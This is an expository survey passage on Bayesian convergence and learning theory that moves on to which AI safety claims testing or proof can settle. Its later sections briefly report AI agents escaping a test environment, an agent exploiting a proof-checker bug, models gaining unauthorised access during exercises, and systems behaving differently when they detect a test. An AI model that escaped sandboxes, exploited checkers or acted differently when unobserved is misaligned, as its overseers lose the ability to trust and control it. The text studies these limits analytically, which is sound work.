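2. By the gambling fact, the probability of a disagreement has at most a 1% chance of ever rising to 0.01.
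3. After *m* observations the inquirer knows whether E is true. Unless the probability of a disagreement has reached 0.01, her probability for H is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and it is on the correct side unless E and H do disagree.

She is therefore more than 98% sure that from stage *m* on, her probability for H will stay within 0.01 of H's truth value. The same argument works for any smaller margins, so she gives probability 0 to her probabilities failing to converge to the truth value.

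David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two inquirers with priors P and Q who see the same data will come to agree if every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Specifically, with Q-probability one, the largest difference between P(A | *x*1, ..., *xn*) and Q(A | *x*1, ..., *xn*) over all events A tends to 0.

Without this condition, agreement can fail. Suppose P treats all biases of a coin as equally likely, while Q gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and spreads the rest evenly over the biases. Then P gives probability 0 to "the frequency of heads tends to exactly 1/2", and Q gives it 1/2. If the coin is fair, Q's probability for this event tends to 1 and P's stays at 0, although their predictions for the next toss converge. Yet an inquirer with prior P is certain that the two will eventually agree about everything, because every event with probability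 0 under Q also has probability 0 under P.

### Where a Bayesian fails

The Bayesian theorem guarantees success on a set of streams to which the inquirer's own prior gives probability one, rather than on every possible stream. An inquirer with a small prior for "there are only finitely many 1s" illustrates the difference.

The inquirer gives probability 1/2 to the account that every observation is the toss of a fair coin. She gives the other 1/2 to the account that the tosses stop after *k* observations and only 0s follow, with conditional probability 1/2 for *k* = 0, 1/4 for *k* = 1, 1/8 for *k* = 2 and so on. If the last 1 so far was observation *m* out of *n* (with *m* = 0 if there has been none), her odds in favour of "only finitely many 1s" are

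(2/3) × 2^(*n* − 2*m*) + (1/3) × 2^(−*n*).

Once she has some data, she therefore favours the hypothesis exactly when the current run of 0s is longer than *m*. If the 1s stop, that eventually happens for good, and her probability tends to 1. Now suppose that the 1s come at observations 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, so that there are infinitely many:

| Observations so far | Last 1 | Probability of "only finitely many 1s" |
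|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11% |
| 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 26 | 9 | 99.4% |
| 27 | 27 | 0.0000007% |
| 80 | 27 | 99.999998% |

She changes sides forever, more confident each time. She fails in this way on every stream in which, for infinitely many *m*, a 1 at position *m* is followed immediately by more than *m* 0s. A fair coin produces such a run after observation *m* with probability at most 2^(−*m*−1). These probabilities add up to less than one in a million from *m* = 20 onwards, and the total tends to 0 as the starting point increases. Her prior therefore gives probability 0 to the set of failures, which agrees with the theorem.

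She could give this one stream a positive probability and so learn to recognise it, but a demon would then find another on which she fails. Changing the prior to repair a failure can even make her fail on more streams. An inquirer who is certain that the coin is fair always gives "only finitely many 1s" probability 0, so she fails exactly on the streams where it is true, and there are only countably many of those. The mixed prior succeeds on all of them but fails on uncountably many others.

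### Kelly's criticism

Kelly objected in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* that the Bayesian guarantee depends on ignoring the data streams that make the problem unsolvable. These streams are possible, even though together they have probability 0. A learning theorist who excluded them would have to state that as a background assumption, which critics could dispute. The qualifier "with probability one" excludes them without stating the assumption.

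Part of the guarantee comes from countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an inquirer gives "there are no 1s" probability 1/2. The probabilities that the first 1 comes at observation 1, 2, 3 and so on must then add up to the other 1/2, so the sum of those not yet ruled out after *n* 0s tends to 0 as *n* grows. She therefore becomes confident that no 1 will come if she keeps seeing 0s. Without the rule, she could give probability 0 to every particular position and still give 1/2 to "there is a 1 somewhere". Her probability for "there are no 1s" would then stay at 1/2 after any finite number of 0s, so she would never converge if there are no 1s.

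Howson (2024) calls countable additivity indispensable for proofs of "with probability one" theorems. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, denied that rationality requires it. He objected that it rules out opinions a reasonable person might hold, such as that every natural number is equally likely to win a lottery.

### Belot's result

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) sharpened the criticism by measuring the failures without using the inquirer's prior. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite sequence can be extended to one that no stream in the set begins with. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is meagre, and its complement is residual. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if it holds on a residual set.

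Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. The mixed prior above is open-minded about the hypothesis "there are only finitely many 1s".

*Theorem.* Suppose a hypothesis is true on only countably many streams, but every finite data sequence is the start of at least one of them. Then any prior that is open-minded about the hypothesis fails on a residual set of streams.

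To prove this, let S*k* be the set of streams on which the inquirer's probability crosses 1/2 at least *k* times. S*k* is open, because *k* crossings take only finitely many observations. Every finite beginning has a continuation in S*k*, because further data can always make an open-minded inquirer's probability cross 1/2 again. The complement of S*k* is therefore nowhere dense, so the streams outside at least one S*k* form a meagre set. On every other stream, her probability never settles on either side of 1/2.

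Two players can build a stream by taking turns adding finite blocks of 0s and 1s. A set of streams is residual exactly when the second player has a strategy that always produces a stream in the set. Against the mixed prior, the second player adds a run of 0s longer than everything before it, then a 1, on every turn, so the inquirer fails whatever the first player adds.

Belot also reports results by the statistician David Freedman about unknown chances. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, as a die does, a Bayesian converges to the true chances as long as she gives positive probability to every region around them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, she may do this and still, with probability one, become ever surer of particular false chances. Some priors always succeed in the infinite case, but typical priors fail for typical chances.

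Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain of success, which he calls a mandatory arrogance. He does not blame them for failing, since any method that stays open-minded about such hypotheses also fails on a residual set. But someone who uses another method can recommend it while admitting that it might fail. A Bayesian's prior supplies both her method and her opinion of it, and it assigns probability 0 to her failure in the hopeless problem as well as in the easy one.

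### Can a Bayesian be modest?

One response is to give up open-mindedness. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, points out that nobody can be open-minded about everything, because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many single streams. He also thinks that closed-mindedness can be reasonable. Suppose an inquirer believes that her data are tosses of a coin whose bias is some fraction. After one head and one tail, she gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the results will eventually be all heads or all tails, which seems reasonable.

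Belot had anticipated the suggestion that priors should never be open-minded about such questions. His example is an observer of Saturn's moon Hyperion who does not know whether its motion is chaotic or has a very long period. Chaotic motion can look periodic for a long time, so she has good reason not to treat any finite record as settling the question. Avoiding open-minded priors also has a drawback. As Huttegger reports, Adam Elga proved that an inquirer whose prior is not open-minded about a hypothesis becomes completely certain about it after some finite stretch of data.

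Huttegger's main reply is that nobody ever observes an infinite stream. He treats infinite streams as idealisations of long finite ones, so he reads the theorem as a claim about large finite samples. An inquirer with the mixed prior gives a probability of less than two in a million to ever being on the wrong side of 1/2 after the first 40 observations. This makes her confidence less mysterious, since it no longer concerns a completed infinity. But the figure still comes entirely from her prior, which assumes that the 1s either stop early or go on like the tosses of a fair coin. On the stream in the table she is on the wrong side at observation 80, so the failure also occurs in finite samples.

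Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against inquirers with a single precise prior but denies that it carries over neatly to inquirers with a set of priors. Each prior in the set gives probability one to its own success but need not give probability one to the success of the others. If the set contains the mixed prior and the prior that is certain of a fair coin, the mixed prior gives probability 1/2 to streams on which the other fails. An inquirer with this set is therefore not certain that all her priors will converge.

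Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines a difficulty specific to imprecise priors. If an agent's set of priors contains every mixture of the two accounts above, with weights between 0 and 1, then after any data her probabilities for "only finitely many 1s" still fill the whole range between 0 and 1. The set keeps her modest but prevents her from learning anything about the question.

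Elga replies to Belot that Bayesians can drop countable additivity. The convergence theorem then no longer holds for every prior, and an inquirer may doubt that she will converge. Nielsen and Stewart make a related argument in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, and compare Belot's argument with de Finetti's because both are objections to a rule that forbids reasonable opinions.

*Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the resulting priors are hardly modest, because they can lead an inquirer towards certainty in a falsehood. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to each of two accounts. In the first, every observation comes from a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. In the second, the coin gives 1 with probability 2/3, but at some stage the tosses stop and only 0s follow. She gives probability 0 to their stopping at any particular stage, so at any finite time she expects that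 they have not yet stopped, and every 0 halves her odds on the second account. If the tosses do stop, the endless 0s convince her of the first account, and so that there are infinitely many 1s. She can work out before seeing any data that conditioning will mislead her in this case.

### Is topological size a measure of how often to expect failure?

Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and three colleagues replied to Belot in 2018 that anyone who let topological size guide her prior would have to hold extreme opinions about frequencies. On a topologically typical stream the frequency of 1s never settles, because the second player in the game can add 0s until it is below 1%, then 1s until it is above 99%, and keep alternating with ever narrower margins. If "typical" meant "to be expected", people should expect coins, births and radioactive decays to behave this way, but those processes do not.

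Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot asked only that Bayesians be allowed some doubt about their own success, not that priors follow topology. They think Cisewski and colleagues attribute conditions to him that are too strong. They are right about his conclusion, but it persuades largely because he calls the failures typical, and Cisewski and colleagues show that "typical" cannot mean "frequent" here. Similarly, the exceptions to Cover's test for rational biases are residual even though they have total length zero.

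Topological size measures how much an opponent could do if he could intervene repeatedly after seeing the data so far. If the set of failures is residual, he can always make the inquirer fail. This matters a great deal when something in the world adapts to the inquirer, and much less when the data come from independent tosses. The probability the inquirer assigns to her own failure is not neutral either, because it is part of the opinion in dispute. How often to expect failure depends on how the world produces the data, which neither topology nor the convergence theorem specifies.

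*Pride and Probability* identifies several natural classes of problems for which Bayesian convergence is typical, and proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence is not typical. Suppose that every sequence of observations is possible and that a hypothesis is decidable in the limit. The hypothesis and its negation are then both countable unions of closed sets. By the Baire category theorem, every finite sequence of observations can be extended until all its continuations lie in one of these closed sets, at which point the data entail the answer. Any prior that gives positive probability to every finite sequence therefore converges to the truth on a residual set of streams. For such priors, Belot's phenomenon arises only where learning theorists have already proved that no method succeeds on every stream.

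### Does conditioning ever cost reliability?

A Bayesian may also do worse than she needs to. The prior that puts probability 1 on a fair coin gives "all ravens are black" probability 0 however many black ravens she sees, so she fails on the stream of only black ravens, where the bold ornithologist succeeds. She would succeed there too if her prior gave that stream any positive probability. In general, if an inquirer can list all the possible streams, she succeeds on every one of them with any prior that gives each a positive probability.

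John Earman conjectured in 1992 that a suitable prior is always available, so that if any method solves a problem on every possible stream, conditioning on some prior solves it too. Juhl (1996), in *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities*, proved this for solvable problems of a broad type. The general case is also true for sequences of observations, as long as the possible observations can be listed. As in the general method for solvable questions, the inquirer starts with a single list C1, C2, C3 and so on of the closed sets that make up the answers. She then builds her prior in steps:

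1. She spreads some probability over C1, so that every finite beginning that fits C1 gets a positive amount.
2. For each beginning at which the data have just ruled out C1, she spreads a further amount over the streams in C2 that start this way. She makes it a tiny fraction of the smallest amount that C1 gave to any shorter part of that beginning.
3. She treats C3 in the same way wherever the data have just ruled out both C1 and C2, with amounts tiny compared with those of C1 and C2, and so on down the list.
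4. She chooses the fractions so that all of them together add up to at most 1, and finally scales the whole to a total probability of 1.

Suppose C3 is the first set in the list that contains the actual stream. The data eventually rule out C1 and C2, which then have probability 0. C3's probability always stays positive. The later sets have probability only on streams that will leave C3 at some future point, and their total probability is at most C3's probability multiplied by the sum of the fractions for those points. As the data grow, fewer of these points remain and the sum tends to 0. Her probability for the answer that contains C3 therefore tends to 1 on every possible stream.

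An inquirer with unlimited computing power thus loses no reliability by conditioning, provided that she chooses her prior to suit the problem. Programs can lose reliability by conditioning. In Kelly and Schulte's example, a program can refute the theory, but no computable Bayesian converges to the truth about it on every stream.

She can also lose the guarantee if she adds newly proposed hypotheses along the way, as Putnam thought scientists do. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn devised a form of Bayesian reasoning that allows this. Sterkenburg and de Heide show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that it does not ensure that the inquirer's predictions merge with those of the true hypothesis, and they offer a revised form that preserves a version of the guarantee.

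Based on his theorem, Juhl advises inquirers to use a prior that is sure to lead them to the truth, when some method is sure to find it and such a prior exists. This rules out the prior with which an inquirer can never learn that all ravens are black, although ordinary Bayesian coherence permits it.

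## Which claims about the safety of an AI system can be verified or refuted?

A tester watching an AI system is in much the same position as the ornithologist. She records one event after another, and a claim about the system's behaviour is true of some infinite sequences of events and false of others. Computer scientists have classified such claims for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, because different classes need different methods of proof.

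### Safety and liveness properties

A run of a program is the infinite sequence of states the program passes through, with the last state repeated forever if it stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider connected this distinction to topology.

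On their definition, a run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. This is what "refutable" means, so the safety properties are exactly the closed sets of runs. A liveness property is one that every finite beginning of a run can be extended to satisfy, so no finite record can refute it. In topological terms, the liveness properties are the dense sets. "Every request is eventually served" is a liveness property, because however long a request has waited, the program may serve it in the next step.

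"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety". Whether an AI system eventually obeys every shutdown request matters for AI safety, but eventually obeying every request is a liveness property, not a safety property.

*Theorem.* Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this, take any property P. Let C be the smallest closed set that contains P, which consists of the runs whose every finite beginning also begins some run in P. Let L contain all runs except those in C but not in P. A run is then in both C and L exactly when it is in P. C is closed, so it remains to show that every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning starts some run in P, that run is in L. Otherwise, every run that starts this way is outside C and therefore in L.

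For example, suppose an agent must not make a payment until a manager approves, and the manager must eventually approve. The first requirement is the safety part, and the second is the liveness part.

Liveness properties vary greatly in how hard they are to assess. One observation can verify "the program halts", but no method verifies "every request is eventually served" even in the limit. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, introduced a finer ranking, based on how often a good event has to occur:

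| Manna and Pnueli's class | The good event occurs | Borel class |
|---|---|---|
| safety | always | closed |
| guarantee | at least once | open |
| persistence | always, from some point on | Σ2 |
| recurrence | infinitely often | Π2 |

The Spot software library can do some of this sorting. One of its functions takes a claim written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing runs, and returns the claim's class in this ranking.

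Manna and Pnueli also warn against specifications that leave out liveness. If the only requirement is that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, a program can comply by never letting any process use it. Similarly, an AI system that refuses every request satisfies any ban on harmful replies.

### Sorting claims about an AI system

Suppose the tester can submit any prompt and records every reply and action, with the time of each. Prompts are finite strings, so she can list them and eventually submit each one.

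The claim "The system refuses these 500 prompts today at fixed settings" is decidable. If the settings make each reply depend only on the prompt, an evaluator can submit each prompt once and read the replies. The claim is easy to settle because it does not cover other prompts, later versions of the system or random variation.

The claim that a system never deletes a backup is refutable, because one deletion refutes it, but it is not verifiable. The same is true of any claim that a system never takes a specified action. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses how agents refuted such a claim in July 2026 by escaping from the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them.

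"Some prompt makes the AI system delete a backup" is verifiable, because one successful prompt establishes it. If the system accepts only prompts up to a certain length, there are finitely many of them, and at fixed settings the claim is decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5000 prompts of exactly 1,000 pieces, so a tester can never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

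The claim that incidents stop after some date has the same form as "there are only finitely many 1s", so it is Σ2, and the same method verifies it in the limit. But no incident-free period, however long, shows that the last incident has occurred.

"One patch blocks every attack" is also Σ2, provided that a single trial shows whether a patch blocks an attack. "Every attack has a patch" is Π2. The two claims differ in the order of "all" and "some", like the two claims about safe actions. Defenders who eventually patch every attack may never find one patch that blocks them all. Attackers who study the current patch before looking for a new attack behave much like the demon, so the worst case is realistic here.

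"Every shutdown request is eventually obeyed" is Π2 as well. If operators restart the system after each shutdown, requests can continue indefinitely. The tester can refute the claim in the limit by watching the oldest request the system has not yet obeyed, as the inquirer in the safe-action example watched the first situation without a safe action.

A deadline makes a claim about obeying shutdown requests refutable. "Every shutdown request is obeyed within ten seconds" is closed, because one request still waiting after ten seconds refutes it. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that receives and grants requests while a clock ticks. A finite record can refute an upper bound on the longest response time, but it cannot refute any bound on the long-run average, because later responses can always change that average.

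The claim "there is some time limit within which every request is obeyed" lies between these two claims. It is Σ2 because it is the union of the claims that every request is obeyed within one second, within two seconds, and so on, each of which is closed. A system that takes n seconds to obey its nth request eventually obeys every request, but it violates this claim.

"The long-run failure frequency tends to *p* or less" is Π3, like the claim that the frequency of heads tends to 1/2, except that only frequencies that are too high count against it. The claim can be true with *p* = 0 even if failures never stop, since a system that fails on tasks 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has a failure frequency that tends to 0. Assessment is easier if the tester can assume that tasks are independent and the chance of failure is constant, because she can then refute in chance the claim that this chance is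 at most *p*.

| Claim about the system | Class | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses these 500 prompts today at fixed settings | clopen | decidable |
| It never deletes a backup | closed | refutable |
| It obeys every shutdown request within ten seconds | closed | refutable |
| Some prompt makes it delete a backup | open | verifiable |
| Incidents stop after some date | Σ2 | verifiable in the limit |
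| One patch blocks every attack | Σ2 | verifiable in the limit |
| Some time limit holds for every shutdown request | Σ2 | verifiable in the limit |
| It eventually obeys every shutdown request | Π2 | refutable in the limit |
| Every attack has a patch | Π2 | refutable in the limit |
| Its long-run failure frequency tends to *p* or less | Π3 | gradually verifiable |

### When the tester can read the program

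The table describes what a tester can learn by watching a program run. If she also has the program's text, the arithmetical hierarchy classifies what a procedure can determine from it. This matters when AI agents write programs and submit them for execution, because someone must decide whether to allow each program before it runs.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who approves or rejects programs under one of three rules, using only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Under the first rule, a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he describes as opening a safe. Under the confidentiality rule, the program receives one of two secret memos, 0 or 1, and must publish the same report either way. Under the response rule, it must eventually answer every input.

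With this restriction, the gatekeeper can recognise all violations of the prohibition but not all programs that comply with it. For confidentiality and response, neither compliance nor violation is always recognisable. The proof uses programs that simulate an arbitrary machine M without showing any of the simulation:

| Rule | Complies exactly if M never halts | Violates exactly if M never halts |
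|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Simulate M and open the safe if it halts | No such construction, because a finite run shows every violation |
| Publish the same report for both memos | Simulate M and publish the memo if it halts | With memo 0, publish 0 at once. With memo 1, publish 0 only after M halts |
| Eventually answer every input | On input *n*, simulate M for *n* steps. Answer if it has not halted, and otherwise loop forever | On every input, answer only after M halts |

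Suppose a procedure eventually approved every program that complies with one of these rules and never approved any other. It would approve the program in the middle column exactly when M never halts. Running the procedure alongside a simulation of M would then solve the halting problem, because one of the two would always give an answer. By the same argument, the right-hand column rules out a procedure that recognises every violation of the other two rules.

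Compliance with the prohibition is Π1, and compliance with either of the other rules is Π2. These levels are exact, because every Π1 question reduces to the first and every Π2 question reduces to each of the other two. A program can therefore decide by trial and error whether another program ever opens the safe, but not whether it keeps the secret or answers every input. Confidentiality is Π2 because every item in one report must eventually appear at the same position in the other, with no limit on the delay. If outsiders could also see when each item appeared, any difference in timing would count as a leak, and confidentiality would be only Π1.

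Pérez-Acle also characterises the rules about visible behaviour for which the gatekeeper can recognise every compliant program. They are the rules for which a mechanical procedure can list finite records such that a program complies exactly when its behaviour includes one of them. This is a computable counterpart of the theorem that verifiable hypotheses are open. The rule "publishes a signed statement before acting" can meet this condition, because nothing a program does later can undo its compliance. Prohibitions fail the condition because a program that never does anything visible complies with all of them, but its record so far could also belong to a program that will later break one.

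For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules fail to approve. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and takes an unsafe action, opening a safe, only if it finds one. Finding one would mean that the rules had approved an unsafe program, so the search never ends and the program is safe but uncertified. In a test with four simple certifiers, 64 to 409 characters long, each uncertified program was only 938 to 949 characters longer than its certifier.

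### What a time limit costs

If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can decide whether a program complies with the prohibition by running it for *T* steps. To check the response rule this way, the gatekeeper also needs a limit on the number of inputs. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly *T* steps in the worst case, allowing for the extra time needed to run one program inside another. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it within *T* steps, the verdict is wrong.

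A real computer has finite memory, so in principle one can decide whether a program running on it will ever open the safe. But a computer with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and by the same argument, any correct checker needs time of roughly that order on some program.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often the difficulty arises without an adversary, with 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe early. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, 30.2% wrongly passed an 8-step test, 2.9% a 16-step test and 0.2% a 32-step test. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. These counts exclude programs whose status could not be settled, which could include some very late violations.

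Longer tests did not remove the errors about confidentiality. At every limit from 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the rejected programs at two of these limits and found that each published the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so at any cutoff one copy was longer than the other.

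The random programs show that hard cases can be rare when nobody is looking for them, but not how often an AI agent would write one, because an agent doesn't choose instructions at random. In another experiment, a program written to defeat the checker fooled every checker that stopped before the full time limit, at every limit tested.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Suppose a gatekeeper must admit some programs and reject others, but may treat the rest either way. Pérez-Acle proves that it can meet these obligations and always reach a verdict exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. If it may leave some programs without a verdict, the set need only be one whose members an algorithm can eventually recognise. The algorithms for safe language generation relied on the same freedom when they excluded more strings than necessary.

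One example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper that admits only these programs can identify them by their text, and they all comply with all three rules. Some existing systems are similar. The verifier for eBPF, which handles extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that the recipient can check.

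These methods can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small machine models, which can be classified exactly. A gatekeeper that admitted only models with no forbidden operation anywhere admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more careful check could admit more of the safe models.

### Other impossibility results from 2026

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that the difficulty of checking arbitrary programs extends to agents built on a language model when the model can run tools, even though the model takes a limited number of steps to produce each reply. The paper describes an agent that runs a harmless program on a computer and, if that program returns a result, runs a dangerous one. This agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program halts. A list of approved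 tools does not solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

Franco and Gershenson also examine agents with limits on memory, on the size of values and on the running time of tools. A program can decide whether such an agent is safe if it can also decide which tools count as dangerous. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Their paper adds to the older theory by locating the obstacle to deciding safety in the loop between model and tools and showing which limits remove it.

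Kang and Kim consider whether a sufficiently good AI could find every exploit. In their system, one component proposes possible exploits, another checks each one, and the search stops after a computable number of attempts. Any exploit the system reports is real, but it misses exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list those programs in a table and so decide safety for all programs, which is impossible. A better proposer finds more exploits in the same time, but a failed search still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

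*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) mostly applies known theorems to AI. Its newer part shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which is too strong for individual systems. If a fixed checker admits only modifications that come with a proof of some property, a proof about the checker can cover every later version, however much the system's behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality.

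*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) adds little. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and Gregory Chaitin proved that a given formal theory cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above a certain threshold. Hasan proves that such a theory cannot establish "this output complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*" when *n* is large. The complexity claim alone makes the statement unprovable, so the result doesn't show that compliance is unprovable. If the policy is that a reply must be no longer than the prompt, a program can check any reply by counting characters, however complex the reply is.

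In the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) collects results on how much computation it takes to verify neural networks. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of network and harder still for one class of transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, so they do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

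### Proving a claim about one program

Like the undecidability of the halting problem, the impossibility theorems rule out a procedure that works for all programs. Kang and Kim stress that the theorems do not rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. Similarly, mathematicians prove particular theorems even though no algorithm decides which statements are provable.

The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes the bad event. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a small program with a budget of $1,000. The program keeps a running total. When the agent requests a payment, the program adds the amount to the total if the result is at most $1,000, and then pays. Otherwise it refuses. The invariant is that the total is at most $1,000:

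1. The total is 0 at the start.
2. A refused request leaves it unchanged, and an accepted one leaves it at or below $1,000.
3. The program has paid out no more than the total.

By induction, the agent never spends more than $1,000 through this program. The proof holds for request sequences of any length, however the agent chooses the requests.

Liveness properties need a different argument, which Manna and Pnueli describe in terms of distance from the good event. Suppose a program keeps shutdown requests in a queue, and in each round it obeys the one at the front and adds new ones at the back. A request with seven others ahead of it has six ahead after one round and none after seven, so the program obeys it in the eighth. The same argument works for any position in the queue, which proves that the program eventually obeys every request, although no finite record of its behaviour would establish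 that.

Such proofs are consistent with the theorem that only open hypotheses are verifiable. An inquirer who watches the program without knowing its text has to allow for any sequence of events. Once she knows the text, her background assumptions allow only the runs that this program can produce. If the claim is true on all of them, it is trivially decidable, and she needs no observations. She still has to work out what the text implies, and the proof does this.

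AI systems can now write some of these proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs, written by Anthropic's model Claude, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Some of the proofs cover only inputs up to a set size. Such a proof covers all of the finitely many inputs within that limit, which testing could rarely do, but it does not cover longer ones.

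Kang and Kim list four assumptions needed to conclude from a proof that a deployed system is safe. One is that the proof checker, itself a program, works correctly. Lean, a widely used checker, has needed fixes for bugs that let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent used one of these bugs to derive a contradiction in two different ways.

The theory in which the proof is written must be consistent. For a claim that something never happens, consistency is enough to make the theorem true. If the program did violate the claim, some finite run would show it, and the theory could prove this by calculating the run step by step, so it would prove both the claim and its negation. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for such proofs cannot prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have studied the standard theories for a century without finding a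 contradiction.

The formal specification must express what people mean by "safe". This is easier for a spending limit than for a ban on harmful advice, since nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice.

Finally, the deployed system must behave like the model in the proof. Kang and Kim apply this to sandboxes, which block a program's forbidden actions instead of proving that the program will never attempt them. A sandbox works only if every route out passes through it, which is another claim that one exception refutes. Similarly, if the agent finds a way into the bank account that bypasses the payment program, the theorem about that program is still true, but the agent can spend more than $1,000.

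## Which safety claims would no record of behaviour settle?

A complete record of an AI system's behaviour would settle the claim "this system never deletes a backup". It might not settle the claim "this system would delete a backup if a stranger offered it money", because if no stranger ever makes the offer, the system may behave the same way whether the claim is true or false.

Philosophers call a claim dispositional if it concerns what a thing would do in conditions that may never arise. In the 1930s Carnap pointed out that "soluble in water" cannot simply mean "dissolves whenever it is in water", because a wooden match that burned up without touching water would then count as soluble. Similarly, "whenever a stranger offers it money, the system refuses" is a closed claim about the record, and it is true of a system that would take any bribe but never receives an offer.

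### Global and local underdetermination

Suppose a hypothesis is true in one possible world and false in another, but both worlds produce the same data stream. A method's verdicts depend only on the data, so they are the same in both worlds. If the method settles on "true" in the world where the hypothesis is true, it also does so in the world where the hypothesis is false. The same holds if it settles on "false" or outputs numbers that tend to 1. Therefore, no method can verify or refute the hypothesis in the limit, or verify it gradually. The hypothesis is not a set of data streams, so it cannot be placed in the Borel hierarchy.

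Kelly calls this global underdetermination. In local underdetermination, the complete stream would settle the hypothesis, but no finite part of it does. "All ravens are black" is locally underdetermined as long as every raven so far has been black. An inquirer can often deal with local underdetermination with a method that converges. If it is global, she needs a new kind of observation or a further assumption.

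If a stranger offers the system money, the system's response becomes part of the record. Whether a claim is globally underdetermined therefore depends on which observations the inquirer can bring about.

### Conditions that a tester can produce

A tester can make the offer herself, or copy the system's files a thousand times and make each copy a different offer. If the settings are fixed, what the system would do with any one input is decidable, and the claim "no input makes it delete a backup" is refutable. These tests enlarge the data stream, and the remaining underdetermination is local, meaning that the data so far may not settle a claim but the full stream would.

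Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper in a similar position, who can read and run every program submitted. The remaining obstacle is "computational, not informational".

But the tester has to be able to write the input down. Some conditions that matter for safety, such as real control of a company's accounts, are hard to put into a prompt. She can simulate them, but the system may detect the simulation.

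### Conditions that the test spoils

The claim that a system behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching is especially awkward to test, because anyone who records its behaviour is watching it. But the claim concerns what the system believes, so a tester could try to mislead it into believing that nobody is watching.

Testers have misled a system by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. The transcripts record what Claude did after being told this, but they do not settle what it would have done if it had known the network was real.

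*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the general argument. Suppose testers observe a system in a finite set of situations, and two possible systems act alike in all of them, whatever signs of a test they pick up, but differently elsewhere. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the system's replies, averaged over the signs the system might pick up. Every factor is the same for both systems, so every test result is equally probable for both, and no rule based on the results can do better than guessing at telling them apart.

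The theorem assumes that two such systems are possible, so its conclusion follows almost immediately, but it still helps in judging what more data would achieve. Repeating the same tests only improves the estimate of probabilities that the two systems share. New tests help only if they reach a situation where the systems differ, and a system that reacts to signs of testing may behave well in every new test that contains those signs.

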